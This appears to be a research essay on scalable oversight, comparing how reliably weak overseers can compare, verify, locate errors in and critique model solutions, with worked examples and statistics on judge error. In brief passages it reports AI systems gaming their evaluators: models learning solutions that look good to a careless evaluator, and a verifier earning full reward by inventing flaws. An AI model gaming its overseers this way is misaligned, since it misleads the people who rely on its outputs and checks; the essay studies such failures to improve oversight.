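# Comparing, verifying, locating errors and critiquing: which judgments weak overseers can make reliably, and how to train on them

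## Four judgments an overseer can be asked to make

Developers now train language models to solve mathematics problems, write code and prove theorems step by step. In much of this training, the model produces solutions, an overseer (a person or another model) judges them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make solutions the overseer rated highly more likely.

For some tasks, a very simple program can be the overseer. If the answer is a known number, the program only has to check that two strings match. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit rewarding correct final answers with taking models from poor to near-perfect scores on two American student competitions within a year. They also point out that a model can reach the right number through bad logic or lucky errors, that a proof usually has no final number to match, and that open problems have no answer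 key. In these cases, an overseer has to read the work.

Mistakes in that reading carry over into the model. Developers often train a reward model to predict how good a solution is, then use its predictions to steer training or to pick among solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) notes that the resulting system is only as reliable as the reward model. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI study of written critiques, warns that if an evaluator does not check carefully, the model may learn to produce solutions that look good to that evaluator but are systematically flawed.

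### Weak overseers

All this gets harder when the model is better at the task than its overseer. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) frames it as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. The alignment researcher Jan Leike presents the problem as a graph in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. AI progress keeps raising the difficulty of the tasks models can do, but not the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate. Leike expected training on human feedback to start failing roughly when models can do tasks too difficult for people to evaluate reliably.

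Better models also make mistakes that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. When the solver was stronger, the judges caught a much smaller share of its wrong solutions and accepted only a slightly larger share of its right ones. Most of these models were small by today's standards, so the sizes of the effects may have changed.

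Even a good mathematician can be a weak overseer if they lack time or the right specialism. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) responded in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a release this large must exhaust the finite supply of human attention. Their essay is a polemic in which they call the release pollution, but their worry about attention applies even if the manuscripts are good.

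Computer-checked proofs relieve only part of this. El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with certificates in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The program can check whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement means what the mathematicians had in mind. The statements they had to audit were much shorter than the proofs (55.6 kilobytes compared with 20.6 megabytes), but contained 218 custom definitions. Four weeks after publication, experts were still disputing the meaning of one of them.

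### The judgments on a small example

How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6? Suppose a model gives this answer, Solution A:

1. There are 25 multiples of 4.
2. There are 16 multiples of 6.
3. The numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 24, so there are 4.
4. 25 + 16 − 4 = 37.
5. The answer is 37.

Solution B is the same except that its third step counts the 8 multiples of 12, which gives a final answer of 33. Solution B is right because a number divisible by both 4 and 6 only has to be a multiple of 12, their least common multiple.

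An overseer can face four different requests about this work, plus a fifth that concerns somebody else's judgment of it.

| Judgment | What goes in | What comes out | Right output here | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Problem, Solutions A and B | The better solution | B | 1/2 |
| Verdict | Problem, Solution A | Correct or incorrect | Incorrect | 1/2 |
| First-error location | Problem, Solution A in numbered steps | The earliest wrong step, or "none" | Step 3 | 1/6 |
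| Critique | Problem, Solution A | A statement of what is wrong and why | "Step 3 misses numbers such as 12" | No fixed level |
| Critique check | Problem, Solution A, a critique of it | Valid or invalid | Valid, for the critique above | 1/2 |

The chance level is the accuracy blind guessing would achieve. Raw accuracies are hard to compare across rows because the chance level differs between them. An accuracy of 60% is slightly above chance on comparisons, where guessing is right half the time, but far above it when the overseer must pick the wrong step out of five or answer "none", where guessing is right about 17% of the time.

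**Comparison.** Researchers usually measure this on pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), smaller models judged the work of larger ones on competition mathematics, exam questions and chess, and the correct solution won between 78% and 92% of such pairings. The alternative is pointwise scoring, which gives each solution a number on its own. Pointwise scores often tie, which is rare in direct comparison. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) gave one judge model 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses and got ties on 60% of them from pointwise scores, against 4% from direct comparison, even though the instructions allowed ties.

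That decisiveness can mislead when both solutions are wrong. For example, a Solution C might forget the overlap and answer 25 + 16 = 41. A careful overseer comparing A with C will probably choose A, which at least subtracts something and lands nearer to 33. But the overseer's output is just "A", the same as if A had been correct, so it gives no warning that both solutions are wrong.

Such a preference may still carry information. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) collected comparisons between wrong answers, reasoning that if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11. The models tested picked the less wrong answer with up to 70.9% accuracy. Their choices are a usable signal of which answer is closer to correct, but don't show whether either is good enough.

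**Verdict.** A verdict on Solution A does give the warning, but its meaning depends on the standard of correctness, which varies between papers. Zhou and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one. Shao and colleagues, who work on proofs, require every step to be justified. Their verifier gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one.

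The two standards give different results for a Solution D that miscounts the multiples of 4 as 24 and the overlap as 7. The errors cancel (24 + 16 − 7 = 33), so the final answer is still right. Correct answers with wrong steps are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions by the open models of the time. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% on grade-school problems and 51.8% on the hardest olympiad-level set.

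**First-error location.** The overseer gives the number of the earliest wrong step. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, a solution has steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁ and the output is an index i, with i = −1 if every step is correct. Because they count from zero, their label for Solution A, where step 3 is the first error, would be 2. Step 4 of Solution A shows why the overseer stops at the earliest error. Its arithmetic is correct but it uses an incorrect value, 4, so two sensible people could disagree about whether to mark it wrong while still agreeing that step 3 is wrong.

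Some overseers score every step without marking where the error is. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) derives the location from the scores by taking the first step whose estimated probability of being valid falls below 0.5. If no step does, the answer is "none".

**Critique** requires the overseer to put the problem into words. A full critique of Solution A might read: "Step 3 counts only multiples of 24, but 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6. The overlap has 8 numbers in it." The overseer has no list of options to guess from, so there is no fixed chance level, and somebody has to grade the text. The number 12 is an example of what *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a witness, an object that certifies an error and that a reader can verify from a local excerpt of the answer.

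**Critique check.** Suppose the critique of Solution A is instead "Step 2 is wrong, because there are 17 multiples of 6." The critique is invalid, because the seventeenth multiple of 6 is 102. Whoever wrote it would still have given the right verdict on Solution A, but for a false reason.

Shao and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a verifier by rewarding it for matching experts' scores on proofs. The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. So they trained a model to check whether the reported issues were real and justified the score, which they call meta-verification. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), oversight experiments tend to record whether a judge reached the right yes-or-no decision, and much less often whether the judge found the real flaw. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges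 Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers who checked this marked 30% to 75% of one weak judge's correct rejections as lucky, meaning that the judge had not done the work that would justify them.

If no critic produces a valid objection, Marro and colleagues claim only that the solution has survived scrutiny. The term "critique" also varies in meaning between papers. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a "critique" takes in two solutions and produces a rationale and an answer to the original question. A "critique of critique" does the same but also takes in two critiques. These tasks differ from the ones in the table, so accuracies on them do not carry over directly.

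### Counting an overseer's mistakes

An overseer who accepts Solution A makes a false positive, and one who rejects Solution B makes a false negative. In training, false positives reward bad reasoning and false negatives withhold reward from good reasoning, so it matters which error an overseer tends to make. Overall accuracy can hide this tendency.

In a sample of 119 judgments from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Claude Opus 4.5 judged answers by the newer Opus 4.6 to puzzles about inferring a rule from examples, and it was right 78% of the time. But 39.5% of the judgments concerned incorrect answers, and the judge accepted about half of those (20.2 of the 39.5 percentage points). It looked competent mainly because most of the answers were correct and it accepted nearly all of the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by separately reporting the share of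 correct solutions that the overseer accepts and the share of incorrect ones that it rejects.

Lightman and colleagues use "false positive" differently, applying it to solutions like D, which reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The two uses are consistent, because a program that compares only final answers accepts Solution D, and that acceptance is a false positive to anyone who cares about the reasoning.

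For first-error location the usual summary is F1. Researchers compute the accuracy on flawed solutions, where the overseer must name the exact step, and the accuracy on correct solutions, where it must say "none". F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the lower number. An overseer with 90% on correct solutions and 30% on flawed ones has an ordinary average of 60% and an F1 of 45%. One who says "none" to everything scores zero. (Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 normally combines precision and recall, so the figures are not interchangeable.)

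### What the judgments are for

The most direct use of an overseer is best-of-N selection, which involves no further training. A model produces N solutions to a problem, and the overseer keeps the one it rates highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so an overseer that rates every solution far too generously still chooses well if it puts the best one on top, but one that gives every solution the same score chooses at random. In Landesberg's example, four candidates have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection yields 0.90, and a four-way tie yields about 0.74 on average.

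An overseer choosing among N solutions can't be right more often than pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that N tries include a success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the formula in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026). For example, if a model gets the divisibility problem right one time in five, ten tries will include a correct solution 89% of the time. An overseer picking blindly among the ten would be right only 20% of the time, and better judgment could raise that to at most 89%.

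The gap is large in practice too. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a coding model fixed 15.9% of a set of software issues on the first attempt, and at least one of 250 attempts succeeded on 56% of them. Automatic tests could identify the successful attempts. On problems without such tests, choosing the most common answer or using a reward model to choose one stopped helping after a few hundred samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept growing. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) still calls verification the critical bottleneck when models generate many attempts.

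The same judgments can also be used to train the model, or to train a reward model that will do the judging later. Outcome supervision uses one label for the whole solution, usually from checking the final answer, so Solution A counts as wrong and Solution D as right. Process supervision uses a label for each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) obtained these labels by asking people to find the first major mistake, then marking every step before it correct and the rest incorrect. Preference training uses comparisons to make the winner of each pair more likely relative to the loser, whether the pair was B against A or A against C.

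## Why the judgments should differ in difficulty

Some of these judgments imply others. An overseer who knows that step 3 of Solution A is its first error also knows that Solution A is wrong. The implied judgment can't be the harder of the two, so these implications give a first idea of how the judgments should rank in difficulty.

### Which judgments yield which others

A first-error location always gives a verdict, because any step number means "incorrect" and "none" means "correct". The verdict can be right even when the location is wrong. For example, an overseer who blames step 4 of Solution A, where the model subtracts the wrong overlap, is still right to reject the solution. So an overseer who derives verdicts from locations gets at least as many verdicts right as locations, provided both use the same standard of correctness.

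An overseer can tell that a solution is wrong without knowing where the error is, because they can check the final answer without reading the steps. For example, they could list the multiples of 4 or 6 up to 100, count 33 numbers, and reject Solution A's answer of 37. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, state the general rule using oracles, imaginary devices that do one task perfectly. If a question has exactly one correct answer, an oracle that solves problems can also verify answers by solving the problem and comparing answers, so verifying can't be harder than solving.

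Re-solving is of limited use for oversight because a weak overseer often can't solve the problem. It also checks only the final answer, so an overseer who relies on it would accept Solution D, where two errors cancel. It doesn't work at all for proofs, because proving a theorem by another route shows that the theorem is true but not whether the first proof is sound.

Verdicts can locate an error if the overseer can judge unfinished solutions. In a 20-step proof, the overseer could check whether the first ten steps contain an error, then keep halving the remaining range, and find the first error in at most five verdicts. Re-solving the problem helps little with verdicts on unfinished solutions, because half a proof has no final answer to match.

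An overseer who correctly judges whether each of two solutions is right can choose between them when exactly one is right. For example, the overseer rejects A, accepts B, and so prefers B. When both solutions are wrong, as with A and C, they get the same verdict, and the overseer needs some other reason to choose.

An overseer can correctly prefer A to C when both are wrong, so a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is correct. Chandak and colleagues argue that choosing is easier than verifying, mainly because an oracle that can verify can also choose, but not the reverse. Their choosing oracle takes a question, one correct answer and some incorrect ones, and returns the correct one. Their verifying oracle takes a question and a single answer, and returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Running the verifying oracle on every option finds the correct one. The choosing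 oracle can't be used to verify, because it works only if the options include a correct answer, and an answer that needs verifying may be wrong.

That guarantee can make choosing very easy. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to answer multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions, and it could often tell which options were wrong from the options alone. It scored 83% on a test of common misconceptions with two options per question, and 41% on a broad knowledge test with ten options, where guessing gives 10%.

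When models also saw the questions, they scored far higher at choosing than at verifying. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because a model got credit for verifying only if it judged every option of a question correctly. With ten options, a model that is right about each one 95% of the time, independently, would get credit for only about 60% of the questions.

A valid critique implies a verdict, because a solution with a real flaw is wrong. It may not identify the first error, since it can describe a later one. The location of the first error isn't a critique either, because it doesn't explain what is wrong. Saunders and colleagues expected models to recognize more flaws than they can explain, just as people tell cats from dogs by intuition but would struggle to say why a particular cat isn't a dog. They were less sure whether critiquing is harder than producing good work. Someone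 may know how to smile for a photograph but be unable to explain why another smile looks fake, while most people find it easier to criticize a weak plot than to write a good one.

### Solving, verifying, and the analogy with P and NP

So far, the argument shows only that verifying is no harder than solving when a question has a single answer. Many researchers who train language models make the stronger claim that verifying is easier. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a typical version: a model that solves a problem has to discover a consistent chain of deductions, while a verifier only has to check the chain it is given.

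The claim draws on complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes all its clauses true. A clause looks like "a or b or not c". Anyone can check a proposed choice by reading through the clauses. Finding one by brute force can mean trying 2^n choices for n variables, or about 10^30 when n is 100. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a 1985 algorithm whose time grows as φ^n, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. For 100 variables, that is still about 8 × 10^20.

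Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Nobody has proved this, and *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists, says the field doesn't even have a viable approach to proving it.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm as n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor. The running time therefore grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any fixed c above zero, but faster than any polynomial. Finding a solution may take less time than the hypothesis implied,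 but no known algorithm makes it as fast as checking one.

The analogy is attractive for oversight because it would let people train models to do things they can't do themselves. Saunders and colleagues argue that a model trained on human evaluations can learn to solve any problem whose solutions people can check, while one trained to imitate human solutions can learn to solve only the problems people can solve.

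A small language model can learn to check solutions to a problem without learning to solve it. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking a proposed trip only requires confirming that it visits each point once and that a line connects each point to the next. The researchers trained two kinds of reward model on pairs of one real cycle and one fake. On new networks, one kind scored the real cycle higher 98% of the time and the other 99%. The more accurate kind could also propose cycles, but it never produced a correct one.

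But even if P ≠ NP, we wouldn't know how many of the tasks we care about are easier to verify than to solve. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so P ≠ NP would mean only that some of those problems are harder to solve than to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in both directions in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

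The theory also assumes an exact checker, such as a program that checks a sudoku or a Lean proof. But a proof in ordinary mathematical prose leaves some steps to the reader, and two experts can disagree about whether a gap is acceptable. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that with an exact checker, anyone can turn verifying into solving by proposing candidates and testing each one, so solving differs from verifying only in the search it requires. With an approximate judge, the same procedure raises the expected quality of the output but can't guarantee that it is correct.

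Complexity theory also usually describes the worst case and how the computation required grows as problems get larger without limit, so we can learn little from it about a particular 20-step proof. The new 3-SAT algorithm is an extreme example. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the version with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could hold.

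When many answers are acceptable, generating one can be easier than judging whether a given answer is correct. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can still be hard to locate. If a tenth of all possible answers are correct, random guessing finds one after ten tries on average.

Computer programs give a sharper example. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. An overseer could reject every program that is too tangled to follow, which would make verdicts easier but produce more false negatives. Verifying can still be easy when there are many correct answers. Half of all whole numbers are odd, for example, and checking the last digit is enough to tell whether a number is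 one of them.

Preparation can make verifying easier too. Wei points out that an answer key or a good set of tests turns a slow check into a quick one. Chandak and colleagues measured this on competition mathematics, using a score where 1 means perfect agreement with the true grades and 0 means no better than chance. The model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 when it judged answers unaided and 0.98 when it had the correct answer to compare them with.

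Researchers also use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between recalling a name and recognizing it in a list. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates this factual gap, which has little to do with P and NP, from the computational one. An overseer might pick the better of two solutions by recognizing it in this way, without being able to check either.

### One witness or every step

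Showing that a solution is wrong takes less evidence than showing that it is right. The number 12 is enough to show that Solution A is wrong. To show that Solution B is right, an overseer has to check every step and also check that the steps together answer the question, since a proof by cases can be correct in every line and still omit a case.

Confirming a solution therefore takes more work the longer the solution is. Once somebody has found a flaw, though, demonstrating it may take no longer in a long proof than in a short one. Finding the flaw is the hard part, since it could be anywhere. Saunders and colleagues make this point about code, where confirming a reported bug is easier than discovering one. They describe the ideal answer as one to which no recognizable critique applies. An overseer then only needs to recognize a valid critique when shown one, but somebody still has to search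 for critiques.

An overseer who finds no flaw has learned less than one who finds a flaw. Suppose an overseer checks 100 proofs, half of them wrong, and spots a flaw in 60% of the wrong ones but never objects to a correct one. The overseer rejects 30 proofs, all of them wrong, and accepts the other 70, of which 20 (29%) are wrong.

### How small mistakes add up

Real overseers also raise false alarms, and these matter more as solutions get longer. Suppose an overseer judges each step of a 20-step proof correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. If the proof is correct, the chance of no false alarm is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

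Now suppose step 10 contains the only error. To locate it, the overseer has to approve the first nine steps and then object to step 10, which happens with probability 0.98^10, or about 82%. Rejecting the proof for any reason is easier. The overseer accepts it only by missing the error and also approving the other 19 steps, with probability 0.02 × 0.98^19, or about 1.4%. So the overseer correctly rejects the proof 98.6% of the time, but in about 17% of cases it rejects the proof and blames the wrong step.

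The same calculation for other lengths, with the only error at the halfway step, gives:

| Steps | Correct proof passes | Flawed proof rejected | Error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98.3% | 90% |
| 20 | 67% | 98.6% | 82% |
| 40 | 45% | 99.1% | 67% |
| 100 | 13% | 99.7% | 36% |

This overseer rejects nearly all long proofs. To pass 95% of correct proofs, the overseer would need to judge 99.74% of steps correctly when proofs have 20 steps, and 99.95% when proofs have 100.

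The same overseer could also compare a correct 20-step proof with the flawed one, by choosing whichever has fewer objections and tossing a coin if there is a tie. This picks the correct proof about 85% of the time. On an even mix of the two proofs, the overseer's verdicts are right 83% of the time and their locations 74%. Comparison does slightly better than verdicts because a false alarm costs less. One false alarm is enough to reject a correct proof, but in a comparison it only produces a tie if the overseer has also caught the real error. (Blind guessing would get only about 5% of locations right, so 74% is still an impressive score.)

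These numbers depend heavily on independence, which is doubtful. Some steps are harder to judge than others, and the harder ones may contain errors more often. An overseer who is always right about 19 easy steps, and right about one hard step 60% of the time, also averages 98%. But if the error is in the hard step, this overseer misses it 40% of the time.

Mistakes can also cluster in particular proofs, which may make the calculation too pessimistic. Suppose an overseer judges 50 correct proofs, objects to every step of one because its notation is unfamiliar, and makes no mistakes on the other 49. They are still right about 98% of steps, but they pass 98% of correct proofs instead of 67%.

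Whether the overseer's mistakes are independent or systematic matters because independent mistakes are easy to fix. If the overseer read each proof three times and took a majority vote on each step, accuracy per step would rise from 98% to 99.88%, and 98% of correct 20-step proofs would pass. But Saunders and colleagues worry that the people who label model outputs miss flaws systematically. An overseer who misses an error because they don't know the relevant theorem will probably miss it on all three readings.

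### The predicted order

For solutions with a single error, these arguments predict that comparing a correct solution with an incorrect one is easiest, followed by giving a verdict, locating the first error, and then writing a valid critique. Checking a critique should be easier than writing one, because the critique shows where to look. We can't tell from these arguments whether checking a critique is easier than comparing solutions or giving a verdict.

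This order is a hypothesis, and there are good reasons it might fail. The reductions concern what an overseer could work out from a perfect judgment, and real overseers may not work that way. An overseer asked only for a verdict may skim the solution, but naming the first wrong step requires close reading, so the harder request could produce better verdicts. Comparison might be harder than expected if the incorrect solution is more polished. When a solution has many errors, critiquing it may be easier than locating the first error, since a critique can point to any of them. A fair test would put each request to the same overseers about the same solutions and measure the results against chance.

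## Comparing solutions

If the arguments so far are right, an overseer should find it easier to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution than to judge either one alone. Whether that holds in practice depends on how noisy comparisons are and on whether their errors are random or systematic. Statisticians could describe noisy comparisons long before language models existed.

### Two models of a noisy comparison

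The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed one model in 1927, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published another in 1952. Both assume that every solution has a hidden quality w, and that an overseer comparing solutions i and j perceives the difference in quality blurred by noise of size σ. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, write both models in the same form:

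P(i beats j) = F((wᵢ − wⱼ)/σ)

In Thurstone's model the noise follows a bell curve, so F is the cumulative normal distribution. Bradley and Terry's model uses the logistic curve instead:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(wᵢ − wⱼ)/σ))

If the two solutions are equally good, both formulas give 1/2. If solution i is better by σ, it wins 84% of the time in Thurstone's model and 73% in Bradley and Terry's. If it is better by 3σ, it wins 99.9% and 95% of the time, respectively. The same overseer can therefore be close to guessing on one set of pairs and almost always right on another, so an overseer's accuracy at comparing means little unless we know which pairs they compared.

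The formulas depend only on differences in quality, so adding 5 to every w doesn't change their results. Comparisons therefore can't show whether the winner is any good.

### When people compare better than they score

You can work out an order from scores but not scores from an order, so scoring might seem at least as informative as comparing. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each task to 100 people and randomly assigned each person to one of two versions. One version asked for a number, such as the distance between two cities. The other showed the questions in pairs and asked which had the larger answer. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

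| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
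| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Search results and taglines have no true answer, so the error for those tasks is the rate at which people disagreed with one another. The times are for the whole task, and people who compared probably had to give fewer answers because the questions came in pairs.

Comparing two things directly produced fewer errors on every task than scoring each one and comparing the scores. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't make direct comparisons by first scoring each thing. If they did, comparisons derived from their scores would be at least as accurate as direct ones.

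The spelling task is the closest to checking a solution, because it depends on finding errors in a text. People who compared two paragraphs still chose wrongly 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Deciding which paragraph has more mistakes requires reading both, while the larger of two circles can be judged at a glance.

Comparisons can produce fewer errors per judgment than scores but could still be worse overall, because each comparison supplies only one bit of information. Shah and colleagues therefore calculated how accurately the qualities of d items can be estimated from n evenly spread judgments. With scores whose noise has standard deviation σ_c, the lowest achievable squared error per item is dσ_c²/n. With comparisons whose noise has standard deviation σ_o, under Thurstone's model, the lowest achievable error is between 0.0008κ · dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n, where κ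 depends on how widely the qualities can spread compared with the noise and is at most 1/4.

The number of items and the number of judgments affect both errors in the same way, so once there are enough judgments, collecting more doesn't favor either method. Comparing gives the smaller error if its noise is sufficiently lower, but the theorem isn't much help in finding the threshold. Since 5/κ² is at least 80, the theorem guarantees a smaller error for comparing only when σ_o is less than about a ninth of σ_c, and the bounds are loose enough that the real threshold could be far easier to meet. The researchers recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. When they fitted the models to their own data, comparisons gave better estimates on the tasks where the noise in comparing was low enough.

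### Finding the best of many solutions

Choosing the best of N solutions takes many comparisons. With 16 solutions there are 120 possible pairs, so comparing all of them costs far more than scoring each solution once. Singh and colleagues designed a procedure called V1-Infer to get by with fewer. The model that wrote the solutions also compares them, as follows:

1. The model reads two solutions side by side and rates each from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins.
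2. Each result gets a weight equal to the difference in ratings divided by 9, with a small minimum so that near-ties still count. A 9–3 win has weight 0.67, and a 6–5 win has weight 0.11.
3. A solution's score μ is its weighted win rate: the total weight of its wins, plus half the weight of its ties, divided by the total weight of all its comparisons.
4. In the coverage phase, the procedure pairs solutions at random so that each one takes part at least once. It then gives extra comparisons to any solution that has had too few, choosing opponents with similar scores.
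5. The remaining comparisons follow the Swiss system used in chess tournaments. In each round, the procedure sorts the solutions by μ and pairs neighbors that haven't met. When the budget runs out, the solution with the highest μ wins.

For example, a solution that wins one comparison 9–3 and loses another 5–6 has an ordinary win rate of 50% but a μ of 0.67/(0.67 + 0.11), or about 0.86. The Swiss rounds pair solutions of similar standing because, under the Bradley–Terry model, these comparisons have the least predictable results and are therefore the most informative.

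Singh and colleagues compared V1-Infer with pointwise scoring, using a scale of 1 to 10 for both methods and 16 solutions per problem. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, chose a correct program on 73.3% of 165 competitive programming problems with V1-Infer and 66.1% with pointwise scoring. The largest gain was 10 percentage points, on problems from HMMT, a student mathematics competition. On 300 real software issues, another model chose a working fix 33.3% of the time by comparing solutions and 28.3% of the time by pointwise scoring. Taking the first attempt worked 26.3% of the time.

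V1-Infer made up to three comparisons per solution in these tests, so some of the gain could have come from extra computation. But when a small Qwen model had a total of 64 calls for writing and judging solutions, comparing them still reached about 45% on programming problems, while scoring them reached only about 33%.

Individual cases show what went wrong with the scores. On one problem, 4 of the 16 programs were correct, but the model gave 12 of the 16 a score of 10 out of 10 and chose one that was too slow. When it compared programs directly, the difference between a fast and a slow algorithm was easy to see, and it chose a correct one. On another problem, the only correct program got 8 out of 10 while an incorrect one got 10, but the correct program won its direct comparisons.

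### What more comparisons can and can't fix

An obvious way to improve noisy comparisons is to repeat them. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) works out how much repetition can help.

Take one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. Let Z = 1 if the judge scores the incorrect one at least as high as the correct one, and Z = 0 otherwise. The chance of this mistake is p, the average value of Z. Because Z is only ever 0 or 1, Z² = Z, so p is also the average of Z². The average of a squared quantity always equals its variance plus the square of its mean. The variance of Z is p(1 − p), so:

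p = p² + p(1 − p)

Buvanesh and colleagues call p² the squared bias and p(1 − p) the variance. Averaging each over every correct–incorrect pair splits the whole ranking error into the same two parts. The variance is large when the judge's verdict on a pair keeps changing. It is zero when the judge always gets the pair right or always gets it wrong, and in the second case the entire error is bias.

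Suppose the judge compares a pair nine times, independently, and goes with the majority. If it misranks the pair 30% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If it misranks the pair 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 73% of the time. A judge facing equal numbers of these two kinds of pair would misrank 45% of them with a single vote and about 42% with nine. With unlimited votes, it would get every pair of the first kind right and every pair of the second kind wrong, so the error would rise to 50%.

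The researchers measured this with their own procedure, SCORPIO. It divides the solutions at random into groups of four and asks the model to rate each group together. It repeats this with new random groups, then chooses the solution with the highest average rating. With 128 solutions, one round takes 32 calls to the model. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than the best accuracy of either V1 or pointwise scoring. On programming problems, the three methods' best accuracies were about equal.

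Even so, SCORPIO's accuracy stopped improving at an average of 14.3 points below the ceiling, pass@128, across two models and three sets of problems. Between 10 and 20 rounds of rating, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. Bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error at 20 rounds, and the researchers estimate by extrapolation that its share would reach 91% to 99% with more computation.

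That last range is less bad than it sounds. With enough repetition, almost every pair is judged either always correctly or always incorrectly, so nearly all of the remaining error has to be bias, however small that error is. The amount of remaining error is more informative. After 20 rounds, the small model Qwen3.5-4B still misranked 17% of pairs of its own mathematics solutions and 23% of pairs of its own programs. Error also remained with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When SCORPIO chose among eight of its attempts per task on a test of command-line work, the success rate leveled off about 9 points below pass@8.

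Using a different judge reduced errors more than adding rounds did. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, the share of misranked pairs fell from 17% to 7% in mathematics and from 23% to 13% in programming. A weak overseer usually can't use a more capable judge, but may be able to combine several judges that make different mistakes. Gemma-4-E4B, another small model, had about the same squared bias on the programs as Qwen3.5-4B, yet the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs, and each was right on roughly half of those.

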